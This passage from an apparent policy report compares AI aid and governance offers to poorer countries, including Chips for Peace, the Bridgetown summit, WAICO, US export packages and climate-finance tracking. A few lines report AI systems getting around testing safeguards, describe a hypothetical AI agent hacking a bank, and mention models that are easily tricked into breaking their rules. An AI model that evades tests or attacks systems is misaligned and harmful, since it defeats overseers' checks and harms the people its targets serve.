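Governments left those contracts to an annex, which they aimed to finish by May 2026. In the talks, developing countries pressed for terms that would bind everyone who used the samples or data. Rich countries with large drug industries wanted looser terms and worried about slowing research. The agreement is not yet in force. No country can sign it until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications. The United States, which has many of the largest drug companies, has left the WHO.

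In AI, poorer countries have nothing to offer that is quite as urgently needed as a sample of a new virus. They do have minerals, sites for data centres, recordings of languages that companies want to serve and, potentially, early reports of incidents. A government that gives these away before negotiating will be in the same position as Indonesia was before 2007, when Indonesia was still sharing flu virus samples without any guarantee of vaccines in return.

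### Chips for Peace and later proposals

The best-known plan to link AI benefits to AI safety is "Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer and co-author of the Windfall Clause, published in Lawfare in 2024. The United States and its democratic allies would start a group whose members made three commitments:

- to regulate frontier AI at home so that it does not endanger the public or other countries
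- to share the benefits of safe frontier AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little
- to work together so that countries outside the group could not undercut the first two commitments

One way to enforce the last of these would be export controls on chips and cloud computing. The plan relies on the fact that the United States and its allies make most of the advanced chips and the machines that produce them. A country that joined could expect help, while one that stayed outside and built dangerous systems could struggle to buy hardware.

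The name refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. That programme is a warning as well as a model, because India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a research reactor it had been given for peaceful use. Canada provided the reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, also for peaceful use.

O'Keefe's outline has stronger safety requirements than most offers to poorer countries, since the founders would have to regulate their own companies. It is weaker on giving countries a say, because the founders would write the first rules and countries that joined later would have to accept them. The outline also has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's clause, so a member that followed the rules and received little in return would have no formal remedy.

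Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation met its standards. Certified countries could then refuse to sell chips to uncertified ones, or to buy goods made there with AI. This puts the pressure on governments, but it can be harsh on a blameless small firm in a country with no regulator.

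No government appears to have adopted Chips for Peace, but the Biden administration's short-lived chip export rule resembled part of it. The rule would have let most countries import about 50,000 advanced GPUs each over two years. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and security could have doubled its limit. This condition was meant more to keep chips from American rivals than to get models tested, and the rule included no fund for countries that couldn't afford the chips.

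President Emmanuel Macron of France revived the idea in November 2026, this time with access to markets instead of chips. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies jointly pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Two weeks later, according to allAfrica, Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles.

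If Macron meant that frontier developers must accept the principles before they sell in Europe, the cost would fall on companies that can afford it. But if the condition also covered a start-up in Nairobi that sells translation software to a French hospital, it would burden a firm that could not build a dangerous model. A threshold based on model capability would avoid this.

### What happened in Bridgetown

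Macron made that argument in a video message to the Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The summit put safety rules and help for poorer countries on one agenda, so it is a good place to look for links between them. 谭 reports that more than 250 people took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society. The organisers had expected about 150. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that they had also expected a senior American diplomat and several Chinese experts, and had kept military AI off the agenda.

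The main proposal came from Guterres. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him asking governments to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. But allAfrica quotes a second version, in which he asked them only to "begin discussions" on a framework, something a government could do by sending someone to one meeting.

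The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models. It would also support every country in putting these into practice. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, had said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own national safety systems.

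The help was less specific. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, Xinhua reports. The summit closed with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which appealed for more investment in AI capacity in the global South. No sum, location or date was reported for either the pools or the Call. In his speech, Guterres again proposed a global fund and said that the UN-backed network of national AI centres now had 27 members, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). That is nearly twice as many as in February.

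It is clearer who signed two earlier texts than who signed the Call. The UN had planned no negotiated outcome for Bridgetown, and press accounts name no signatories to the Call. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of frontier models started with 21 countries and the European Commission. The appeal had 32 countries three days before the summit. The Paris text had 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by the day of the summit.

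The safety demands in these texts go further than the Call's promises on development. The Nordic appeal calls for mandatory testing, according to Stanciuc. It opens by mentioning AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Finland's transport ministry thought the summit had brought safety and development together. In its account, the main message was well-governed AI whose benefits are shared more evenly (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*). The transport minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Nordic appeal.

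Most of the proposals do not depend on one another, though.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Reported condition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management framework within a year | All governments | None; it includes support, but no duty waits for the support |
| Regional GPU pools | Governments, businesses, philanthropies | None |
| More investment in AI capacity | Governments, companies, lenders, foundations | None |
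| "Kill switch" (Mottley) | Companies that sell AI | No sale without the switch |
| Payment for damage by AI agents (Mottley) | Frontier AI companies | None |
| Market access (Macron) | Presumably AI companies | No access without accepting the Paris principles |

So the help and the rules were not linked. A country could use the GPU pool without adopting the framework, and adopting the framework did not guarantee access to GPUs. This does little harm while the framework is voluntary, because no country is obliged to follow it. But voluntary standards tend to become requirements. If a development bank required compliance with the framework before lending money for a data centre, Malawi would have to comply to get the loan and would still have no promise of support. Governments that want the support to come first should write that into the framework now, while the text can still be changed.

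The timetable may slip. AFP's report in The Express Tribune calls international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" because the United States and China are competing for the lead. In September President Trump had hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on safety. On the day of the summit, governments had not yet chosen Guterres's successor, who would have to see the framework through.

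### Mottley's "kill switch" and the bill for damage

Both conditions discussed in Bridgetown applied to sellers of AI. An interviewer asked Mottley whether a frontier company should cover the damage if its AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados needed a "kill switch" to shut off a company's models in an emergency. Mottley said yes to both, and said the power to stop a product she had bought "has to be a condition of the sale".

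This reverses the usual bargain, in which the rich supplier sets the conditions and the poor customer accepts them. Microsoft could suspend an Indian oil refiner's email in 2025 because it controlled the service. Mottley wants customers to have leverage over their suppliers too.

To switch off a company's service, the government could order internet providers to block it, or the contract could oblige the company to close every account in Barbados within an hour of a request. Either would help if a hospital system running on a foreign model began to give dangerous advice. Barbados would need an older system or a second supplier ready, because losing the service without a replacement would also do harm.

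A switch would do little about the hacked bank. The attacker could be using the model from another country, where Barbados cannot turn it off, or running a downloaded open-weight model that nobody can recall. The British government made much the same point in September 2026 when it rejected a national kill switch, arguing that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would achieve little if they remained available or other people built them elsewhere, as Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports. The argument is sound for attacks from abroad. But Mottley was talking about products she buys, and the argument is much weaker when a country's own hospitals use a faulty product.

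Liability would cover part of what the switch can't. If the company had to pay for the hacked bank, it would have a reason to prevent the attack wherever the attacker was. But a frontier company may have no office or bank account in Barbados for a court to seize. In that case a court in California would have to enforce the judgment, and the company's lawyers would argue that the attacker was to blame. The company could also decide that a market of fewer than 300,000 people isn't worth the risk and stop selling there.

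Caribbean governments would do better to negotiate together. One purchasing contract for the whole region could include a shutdown clause, a cap on damages at a level an insurer would cover, and the supplier's agreement to accept arbitration. The supplier would keep a market of several million people and know its largest possible loss. The European Union, as a larger buyer, could help even more by putting the same clauses in its own contracts and letting other governments copy them. A supplier could then hardly tell Barbados that the terms were impossible.

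### Are conditions on help coercive?

Governments that distrust conditions on help can point to the rules on money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which has about 40 members, writes those rules and puts countries that fall short on a public "grey list". Most countries on the list are not members. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that money flowing into a country fell by an average of 7.6% of its GDP after it went on the list. Trager and colleagues took the Task Force as one of their models for certifying AI regulation, so it is reasonable to fear that AI rules could work the same way.

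Some conditions, though, are offers rather than threats. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick separated the two by asking what would otherwise have happened. An offer makes people better off than they would have been, and a threat makes them worse off if they refuse. If a donor offers Malawi a server on condition that it reports AI incidents, Malawi loses nothing by refusing. If an exporter stops selling chips that Malawi could buy last year until Malawi signs an agreement, refusing leaves Malawi worse off. By this test, Chips for Peace contains offers to countries that can't afford chips and threats to countries that can.

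Nozick also thought the comparison depends on what people have a right to expect. Campaigners who believe AI companies took the South's data without paying see benefit-sharing as a debt. A debtor can't attach conditions to repayment, so to them even the server with a condition looks like a threat. Donors and campaigners can therefore agree on the facts of an offer and still disagree about whether it is coercive.

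Some help makes people safer even without conditions, because of what it pays for. A team in Durban that tests models in Zulu will find gaps in the safeguards whether or not South Africa has signed any agreement. Many donors would reply that unconditional help does not improve safety, and that their voters will not pay for a rule that nobody has to follow. They are right that a grant without conditions doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, but it can still fund this kind of testing.

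Making aid conditional on safety rules also doesn't guarantee that recipients will enforce them. A ministry may accept the money and pass the law but never hire the inspectors. Tokhi and colleagues surveyed officials, who expected compliance to rise about as much from letting all members take part in decisions as from threatening sanctions. If the officials are right, donors could get a similar improvement by giving recipients a say in the conditions, and would cause less resentment.

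Conditions are easiest to defend when they concern the help itself. A donor who pays for 1,000 GPUs can fairly require the recipient to have a security team and check who uses the GPUs, since a careless host would endanger other countries. It is harder to justify requiring the recipient to support an unrelated limit on open-weight models in exchange for the same GPUs. Such conditions will also be harder to enforce where a rival power offers similar help without them.

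### Why AI is not like ozone

The ozone treaty worked, which makes it a tempting model for people who design AI agreements. Its donors paid China and India to give up chemicals that the two countries would otherwise have used in huge amounts, so each factory the fund converted removed some of the danger. The same bargain does not fit frontier AI, because the risky activity takes place in a few rich countries and China. Paying Malawi not to train a frontier model would not reduce the danger, because Malawi could not train one anyway.

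This weakens the case for conditional help to the poorest countries, because donors would gain very little safety by pressuring them. It also weakens those countries' bargaining position. India could make the 1987 ozone treaty much less effective by staying out, but the United States and China could agree on limits for frontier AI without Malawi and get nearly all of the benefit. Even a generous fund for poorer countries could not make up for the lack of an agreement between those two.

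The order of duties in the ozone treaty suits AI. Rich countries cut first, paid for poorer countries' cuts, and gave them ten more years. An AI agreement on the same pattern would start with testing and reporting by the countries that have frontier developers. Others, such as the Gulf states and perhaps Kenya or India, would follow once they hosted data centres large enough to train dangerous models. Making access to chips conditional on safety rules makes more sense for these countries than for those without such data centres, because their rules could prevent the training of dangerous models. The ten-year delay would need to be shorter, or to depend on data centre size instead of a date, because AI changes much faster than refrigeration technology.

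Even the poorest countries could contribute early warning, which other countries need. An attacker might try a new AI-driven fraud or cyberattack first in a country with weak defences. Citing the World Bank, Gill said before the summit that high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. The Bank counts about 25 low-income countries, so most must lack a team of their own. If a team of ten people cost $1 million a year, including equipment, twenty more teams would cost $80 million over four years, under 3% of what Guterres wanted for the global fund.

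An agreement could make Malawi's duty to report conditional on funding. Donors would pay for Malawi's team, and six months after the first payment Malawi would have to start sharing reports of serious AI incidents. If a year's payment didn't arrive, the duty would lapse until it did. Malawi could also ask for something in return for the reports themselves, as Indonesia did for its flu samples. For instance, a developer that received a warning from Malawi would have to send back its fix, and say within 30 days whether the same attack had worked anywhere else.

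## Comparing the offers of China, the United States and AI companies

Malawi can get help with AI without waiting for an agreement that rewards it for reporting AI incidents. China, the United States and several AI companies already offer training, models or data centres, and none of them requires incident reports in return. A government can accept several of these offers at once, alongside anything the UN provides. To compare them, it needs to know what each supplier provides, who can withdraw it, what the supplier wants in return, whether the offer comes with safety duties, and whether the recipient has a say in any decisions.

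INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, describes two rival strategies. The United States relies on its control of chips and other core technologies, while China relies on easy access, training, infrastructure and international bodies. This description was fair in August, but China has since proposed export controls of its own.

### China's new AI organisation

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and eight more signed soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37 countries, of which 16 are in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Eleven were among the least developed countries when they signed. The members have about two-fifths of the world's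 people, and China accounts for a large part of that share. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate of nearly half, which is too high.

Several governments that object to Western AI rules have joined. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Ishaq Dar signed for Pakistan. Two months later, he warned the Security Council about gatekeeping. South Africa and Brazil also signed. Barbados, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo did not, nor did India or any G7 country.

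The agreement gives members more formal power than most offers do. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that a Council of member states makes decisions. Two-thirds of the members must attend, and they try to reach consensus. If they can't, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of those present and voting. Once all 37 countries have ratified the agreement, 25 votes will pass a proposal at a full meeting and 13 will block one. The 13 African members could therefore block a proposal that all the other members, including China, supported.

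Countries that ratify late may have no say in the most important decisions. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and the Council still has to write its rules of procedure and financial regulations. With three members, any two would be enough for a meeting, so China and one partner could settle those rules. A government that wants a say in them should ratify early, or ask for the first Council meeting to wait until more members have joined.

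WAICO's funding is even less settled. Members will pay yearly dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes of contribution and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also earn money from projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals, provided that the Council approves and the gifts do not distort WAICO's purposes. Nobody has announced a budget. If China, the host, pays most of the budget, other members may hesitate to outvote it.

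WAICO's members commit to addressing AI risks together and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". The agreement covers only civilian AI and, as Magliveras describes it, requires no tests, sets no reporting deadlines and does not limit the release of models. Chinese state television presented this freedom as an attraction, saying in a report carried by Yicai in July 2026 that joining will not put "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development or affect its work with others. WAICO might still write standards later, because one of its functions is to align governance rules and technical standards.

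Critics mostly worry about those standards. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees Chinese diplomacy moving from infrastructure towards rewriting the norms and institutions of AI governance. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argues that meetings and training courses gradually shape what officials regard as best practice. Caster expects those practices to include state control of information. In the same collection, Veronika Blablová, who studies China's foreign relations, argues that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) mostly brings together work that China was already doing with individual countries. Blablová thinks its main benefits to China may be a standing group of supporters at the UN and openings for Chinese technology.

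Both could be right, since a body with few projects can still train officials and collect votes. The UN has not yet committed itself. Guterres attended the signing, but Jason Slater, who heads AI work at the UN's industrial development agency, said "We will observe, we will wait and see", according to China Economic Net's *New AI initiatives create 'window of opportunity' for developing countries* (2026).

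### Training places and open-weight models

China's capacity-building plan of September 2024 promised developing countries ten training programmes by the end of 2025. In July 2026 China also pledged 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, fewer than the number of people who finished the Saudi online course in a single year. Divided equally among the more than 130 countries of the G77, the pledge provides fewer than eight places per country each year. Even that number could make a real difference to a small ministry if the courses taught officials to test a model or negotiate a contract, but it would make very little if they mainly toured factories. Xi Jinping also promised regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings.

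The models are a much larger offer, although private companies make them and anyone can download them without joining anything. American and Chinese officials cannot delete a copy stored on a server in Lilongwe. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that in August Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third on one index of AI models, behind two from Anthropic. It also cost much less to run than the leading American models.

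The server is the expensive part. A model of this size may need two eight-chip servers, which would cost roughly $380,000 to $500,000 a year at the H100 rental prices given earlier. A smaller model would be enough for crop advice.

The recipient also takes over the safety work. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into breaking their rules than comparable Western ones. Political censorship is another problem, but engineers can reduce it. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and published the result. A ministry could do something similar for a few subjects it cared about, if it had the engineers.

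A country that uses an open Chinese model can't be sure of getting the next one. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who has written for CEIAS, points out that when anyone can run a model, its maker can hardly charge a premium for it. Chinese AI companies have made great technical progress but little profit. Some may respond by keeping their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025.

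### China's draft export controls

Beijing may also decide for them. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (October 2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, sets out what the draft would mean for a foreign customer:

- Using a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not need a licence.
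- A Chinese company that deployed a restricted model abroad, for example on an Indonesian ministry's own machines, would need one.
- Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and later open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

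The exemptions are generous, and the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. But the draft favours forms of access that a supplier can cut off. A government could keep using a restricted model on Chinese machines without a licence, but would need Beijing's permission to run it on its own machines, which would give it more control. This fits poorly with China's 2025 action plan, which calls AI "an international public good" (Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

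The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. If so, the draft would be a frontier-risk rule, since licensing would let officials stop the export of a model good at designing pathogens. It would also be a rule that one powerful country wrote alone. Xi had presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's members could test that claim by asking for written reasons whenever Beijing refused one of them a licence, and for a right to have the refusal reviewed.

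### The American AI package

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It offers what the order calls a full-stack package, meaning everything a customer needs to use AI, from one group of American-led suppliers. The programme works in four steps:

1. Companies form a consortium and propose a package of chips, storage, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as farming or health.
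2. They name the countries they want to sell to, say who will build, own and run the data centres, and list the federal support they want.
3. The Commerce Department, after consulting other departments, chooses which proposals to back.
4. The chosen packages become eligible for government loans, guarantees, investment, insurance and feasibility studies.

Having one consortium responsible for making the parts work together might suit a country that lacks specialists, but the country would have to negotiate with that same consortium if the price rose. Most of the support is credit that the country would have to spend on American products and repay.

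The order's stated purpose is to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. Every package must comply with American export controls and rules on end users, and include measures to protect the models and systems from attack. These security duties are useful, but the order has no provision for buyers to test models for dangerous abilities, report AI incidents or support any international safety rule.

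In New Delhi in February 2026, the White House made the offer more attractive to buyers. It said leading local companies could join the packages, the Peace Corps would send volunteers with technical skills, and a new World Bank fund would help countries adopt AI. A local company that took part could keep some of the income and skills at home, but its government would still have no vote on which exports Washington allows.

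The largest American AI deals abroad have gone to countries that can pay, and they show what Washington asks for in return. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Emirates had also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as their own, which a poor country such as Malawi could not do. Kazakhstan, a middle-income country, announced an agreement the same month to buy up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips.

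American policy has also been hard to predict. The United States withdrew its chip export rule in May 2025, four months after issuing it. Blablová mentions a brief period when foreign access to Anthropic's models required export licences, and suggests that China might look like the steadier partner. China has compared less favourably since October.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI have promised

Microsoft made the largest company commitment to the global South. It said in February 2026 that it was on pace to invest $50 billion there by the end of the decade. This is almost seventeen times what Guterres wanted for the Global Fund for AI, but much of the money will build data centres that Microsoft owns and sells services from. Microsoft had already announced $17.5 billion for India. If that counts towards the total, as seems likely, more than a third will go to one large market.

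A data centre nearby can still help. Services respond faster, the government can regulate the machines, and local people get some of the jobs. In return, the host country supplies land and a great deal of electricity. A project that G42 and Microsoft planned together in Kenya would have strained the national grid. Ministries that build on Microsoft's software will also find it harder each year to change supplier.

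Microsoft also promised to teach AI skills to 20 million Indians by 2030, far more than China's 5,000 places. Presumably most of them will learn to use AI tools, often Microsoft's own, and few will learn to adapt a model.

OpenAI's best-known commitment to Africa is much smaller and closer to a gift. In January 2026 it and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon1000, a plan to bring AI to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The partners put its value at $50 million, or $50,000 per clinic. That total includes technology and technical support as well as cash, so the commitment looks more generous if they price the technology higher. A nurse who sees sixty patients a day could benefit a good deal from help with records and referrals. Before relying on the service, Rwanda's health ministry would need to know what it will cost after 2028, whether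 OpenAI can use the patient data, and whether the software runs on any other company's model.

Consumers face a simpler version of the same exchange. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indians who signed up a free year of ChatGPT Go, which normally cost ₹399 a month. Users got a better model than the free tier's, while OpenAI got conversations it could use for training unless users opted out, and a chance to turn those users into paying customers.

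### The offers side by side

| | WAICO and Chinese training | Chinese open-weight models | American packages | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | A vote, seminars, introductions to suppliers | Models to run and alter | Chips, cloud, models and applications, often on credit | Data centres to rent from, courses, some free tools |
| Who can take it away | China can stop the training | Nobody, for copies already downloaded; the makers or Beijing, for later models | The US government and the suppliers | The company or its home government |
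| What the supplier wants | Dues and, critics say, support at the UN | Wide use of its technology | Payment, obedience to export controls, less use of Chinese technology | Customers and sometimes data |
| Safety duties | None so far | None that anyone can enforce | Cybersecurity and rules on end users | The company's own terms of use |
| Whether the recipient helps decide | Yes, within WAICO | No, but it can change its own copy | It can negotiate, and local firms may take part | It can negotiate, if its market is large enough |

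WAICO is the only one of these offers that gives governments a formal vote, so it does more than the American offer to address the complaint about lacking a voice. But the vote covers only WAICO's own work, not Moonshot's next release or Beijing's export licences. Similarly, a seat at the UN's Dialogue gives nobody a say over OpenAI.

None of the suppliers requires poorer countries to accept frontier-risk rules in return for help. That spares them the accusation of buying signatures, but it also means that their offers, which are far larger than the UN's, do almost nothing to spread such rules.

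### How competition affects bargaining and safety

Some governments are accepting more than one offer. Eight of the first 14 countries in the UN-backed network of national AI centres have also signed the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan has a centre in that network, belongs to WAICO and has arranged to buy American chips, so its president gave nothing up when he praised China's leadership in Shanghai.

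A country can use a second offer to improve the first, even if it never takes the second. Suppose an American consortium offers Zambia a small data centre for $40 million and insists on running it for ten years. If a Chinese company will build a similar one for $35 million and hand it over after three, Zambia can ask the consortium to shorten its contract. Small countries can't keep doing this indefinitely, however, because a ministry with twelve engineers would struggle to maintain two incompatible systems.

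Accepting a rival supplier's offer can also cause trouble. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips. The US Commerce Department had warned a week earlier that using those chips could break American export rules. Malaysia withdrew the statement within a day. Its data centre industry depended on American chips, so it could not easily use the Chinese offer.

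Competition makes safety conditions easier to avoid in much the same way. If one donor requires a country to check who uses its GPUs and another supplier offers the same GPUs without checks, the country can take the second offer. To remain competitive, the first donor may then drop its requirement. The alternative offer also gives officials who would have accepted a reasonable safety rule a reason to question it.

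How easily a country can do this depends on what it is buying. Conditions on open-weight models are nearly useless, because anyone who dislikes the conditions can download a different model. It is much harder to escape conditions on large numbers of advanced chips, because American companies design most of them and China has had few to spare for export. So a rule requiring sites with tens of thousands of GPUs to monitor large training runs could survive competition for some years, though a rule about which chatbot a clinic uses probably could not.

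The obvious remedy is for the suppliers to agree on minimum security standards, such as a security team and identity checks at every large cluster. Neither the United States nor China wants to be attacked with chips it supplied, so this agreement is more plausible than most between the two. But customers might see it as another Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporters set the terms among themselves. They would have less reason to if countries that host data centres, such as Malaysia and South Africa, helped write the standards and could appeal when a supplier refused to sell.

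Some safety measures need no agreement because buyers want them. A health ministry comparing two medical assistants has good reason to prefer the one that makes fewer mistakes in Zulu. If the ministry publishes its test results, suppliers will compete to improve their scores. Buyer demand can reduce harms that fall on the buyer, but it does nothing about a model that helps a stranger abroad build a weapon, since the ministry's patients would be no worse off if it bought that model.

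### Reducing dependence on any one supplier

In *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, an article from the conservative Hudson Institute, Cronin warns that China's mix of models, training, standards and infrastructure will leave countries dependent on it. The warning is reasonable, but it applies equally to an American package that supplies everything from the chips to the applications. The risk depends less on the supplier's nationality than on how hard it is to switch suppliers. Replacing one downloaded model with another may take a few weeks of testing, while moving a health service off a cloud that also holds its records, logins and payment system could take years.

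Common technical standards would lower that cost. According to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), one of WAICO's main functions is to make different systems work together. The members should ask whether this includes systems from outside China. A standard that lets Chinese products work only with each other would make leaving harder.

Smaller suppliers offer another option. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on more than a thousand languages, and published its training data and methods as well as its weights. Apertus was already well behind the leading models then, but it may be good enough for sorting letters or translating forms. A country can also inspect how the developers made it, which isn't possible with Kimi K3 or any leading American model.

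UNDP has tried to avoid relying on a single host. Since 2024 it has worked with the DFINITY Foundation, also Swiss, on digital credentials that help small firms prove their record to lenders, beginning in Cambodia. DFINITY develops the Internet Computer, a network that runs each program on machines in several independently owned data centres. The machines check one another's results, so if one operator goes bankrupt or obeys an order to shut down, the others carry on.

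This would protect a government against the kind of suspension that hit the Indian oil refiner. It is better suited to records and ordinary applications than to large models, which need many GPUs close together. Cambodia would no longer depend on Microsoft or Huawei, but it would depend on the people who hold and lock up the network's digital tokens. They vote on how to run the network, with more votes for those who hold more, so Cambodia would have no say over changes unless it bought tokens. It would still need its own copy of the data and a version of the program that runs on ordinary servers.

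## Checking whether promises are kept and whether aid buys agreement

Much of what China, the United States and the AI companies have offered is still a promise. Rich countries have made similar promises about climate change since 2009, and researchers have worked out ways to check how much money arrived. The same checks work for AI. Money that does arrive raises the suspicion that it bought the recipient's agreement, and political scientists have studied whether aid has this effect.

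### How to follow a pledge

1. Find the announcement, and write down who promised the money, how much, by what date and from which budget. If the donor promises to "mobilise" or "catalyse" a sum, it expects somebody else to pay most of it.
2. Look for a legal commitment, such as a signed grant agreement or a budget that parliament has passed.
3. Look for payments, in the recipient's accounts as well as the donor's.
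4. Separate grants from loans, and estimate how much of each loan is really a gift.
5. Ask what the donor would have given anyway. If it took the money from a vaccination programme in the same country, the country has gained much less than the pledge suggests.

Suppose a donor announces $50 million for AI in Malawi. It signs agreements for $40 million and after three years has paid $25 million. Of this, $10 million is grants and $15 million is a loan on such easy terms that $5 million of it amounts to a gift, so Malawi has received gifts worth $15 million. If the donor also cut its health aid to Malawi by $6 million to help pay for this, the additional gifts come to $9 million. All of these figures are accurate, but the donor will probably publicize the $50 million.

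### The $100 billion climate promise

In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in poorer countries, and later extended the promise to 2025. By the OECD's count, which the donors requested, they missed the target in 2020 and 2021 but passed it in each of the next three years, reaching $136.7 billion in 2024.

The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* divides that total into four parts: money from governments, money from development banks and climate funds, export credits, and private investment that public money helped to attract. Poorer countries own part of the development banks, so the OECD credits rich countries with only $50.5 billion of the $71.3 billion that the banks provided in 2024. Private investment can make the total grow even when governments give less. In 2024 public finance fell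 by 2.6% while private finance rose by a third, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026).

The OECD's public total of $101.6 billion mostly records commitments. Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, in *The Climate Finance Files*, matched commitments to payments, project by project, and could trace only $60.4 billion that rich countries paid in 2024. (Four development banks publish no payments for individual projects. Including an estimate for them would raise the figure to about $65 billion.)

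Broken promises explain at most part of the missing $41 billion. The OECD counts nearly $12 billion of it that does not appear in the donors' own project records. The other $29 billion is the amount by which new commitments exceeded payments that year, and about half of that is probably still to come, because donors pay most money years after they promise it. Rivera and colleagues also looked into the 50 largest commitments from 2013 to 2019 that they could not match to any payment. Donors had paid about a fifth of that money in full, under separate records, and part of another 22%. Almost a fifth had been cancelled or never taken effect. Outsiders could not tell what had happened to much of the rest.

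Oxfam, a charity that campaigns against poverty, gets a much lower figure because it counts what the help cost the donors. In *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026) estimate the real value of the help in 2024 at $32.5 billion to $44.5 billion, no more than a third of the official total. They leave out private investment and make two further adjustments.

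The larger adjustment is for loans, which made up 65% of public climate finance in 2024, according to Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion*. The OECD counts a loan at its full value, while Oxfam counts only the part that amounts to a gift. Suppose a country borrows $10 million for ten years at 1% interest, when a commercial lender would want 5%. The repayments are worth about $6.9 million today, so Oxfam would count a gift of about $3.1 million, while the OECD would count the full $10 million. A loan at the full market rate would add nothing to Oxfam's total, and the lender might profit from it.

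The smaller adjustment is for projects that are only partly about climate. If climate was a secondary aim of the example project, Oxfam's low estimate would count 30% of the $3.1 million. Donors also discount such projects, but mostly by less.

| Way of counting climate finance in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Everything that counts towards the goal (OECD) | $136.7 billion |
| Public money, mostly commitments (OECD) | $101.6 billion |
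| Public money traced to payments (Rivera and colleagues) | $60.4 billion |
| Value as a gift for climate purposes (Kowalzig and colleagues) | $32.5–44.5 billion |

The last row includes money that donors have promised but not yet paid, so a count that applied every check would probably be even lower.

Both the OECD and Oxfam can defend their figures, and Kowalzig and colleagues say the official numbers are not wrong under the rules donors agreed. A $10 million loan pays for $10 million worth of solar panels, so a minister planning construction needs the OECD's figure, which counts the full sum. Oxfam's figure is more useful to a minister asking whether rich countries have borne a fair share of the cost. Because governments never agreed on a definition of climate finance, each side could count in the way that suited it.

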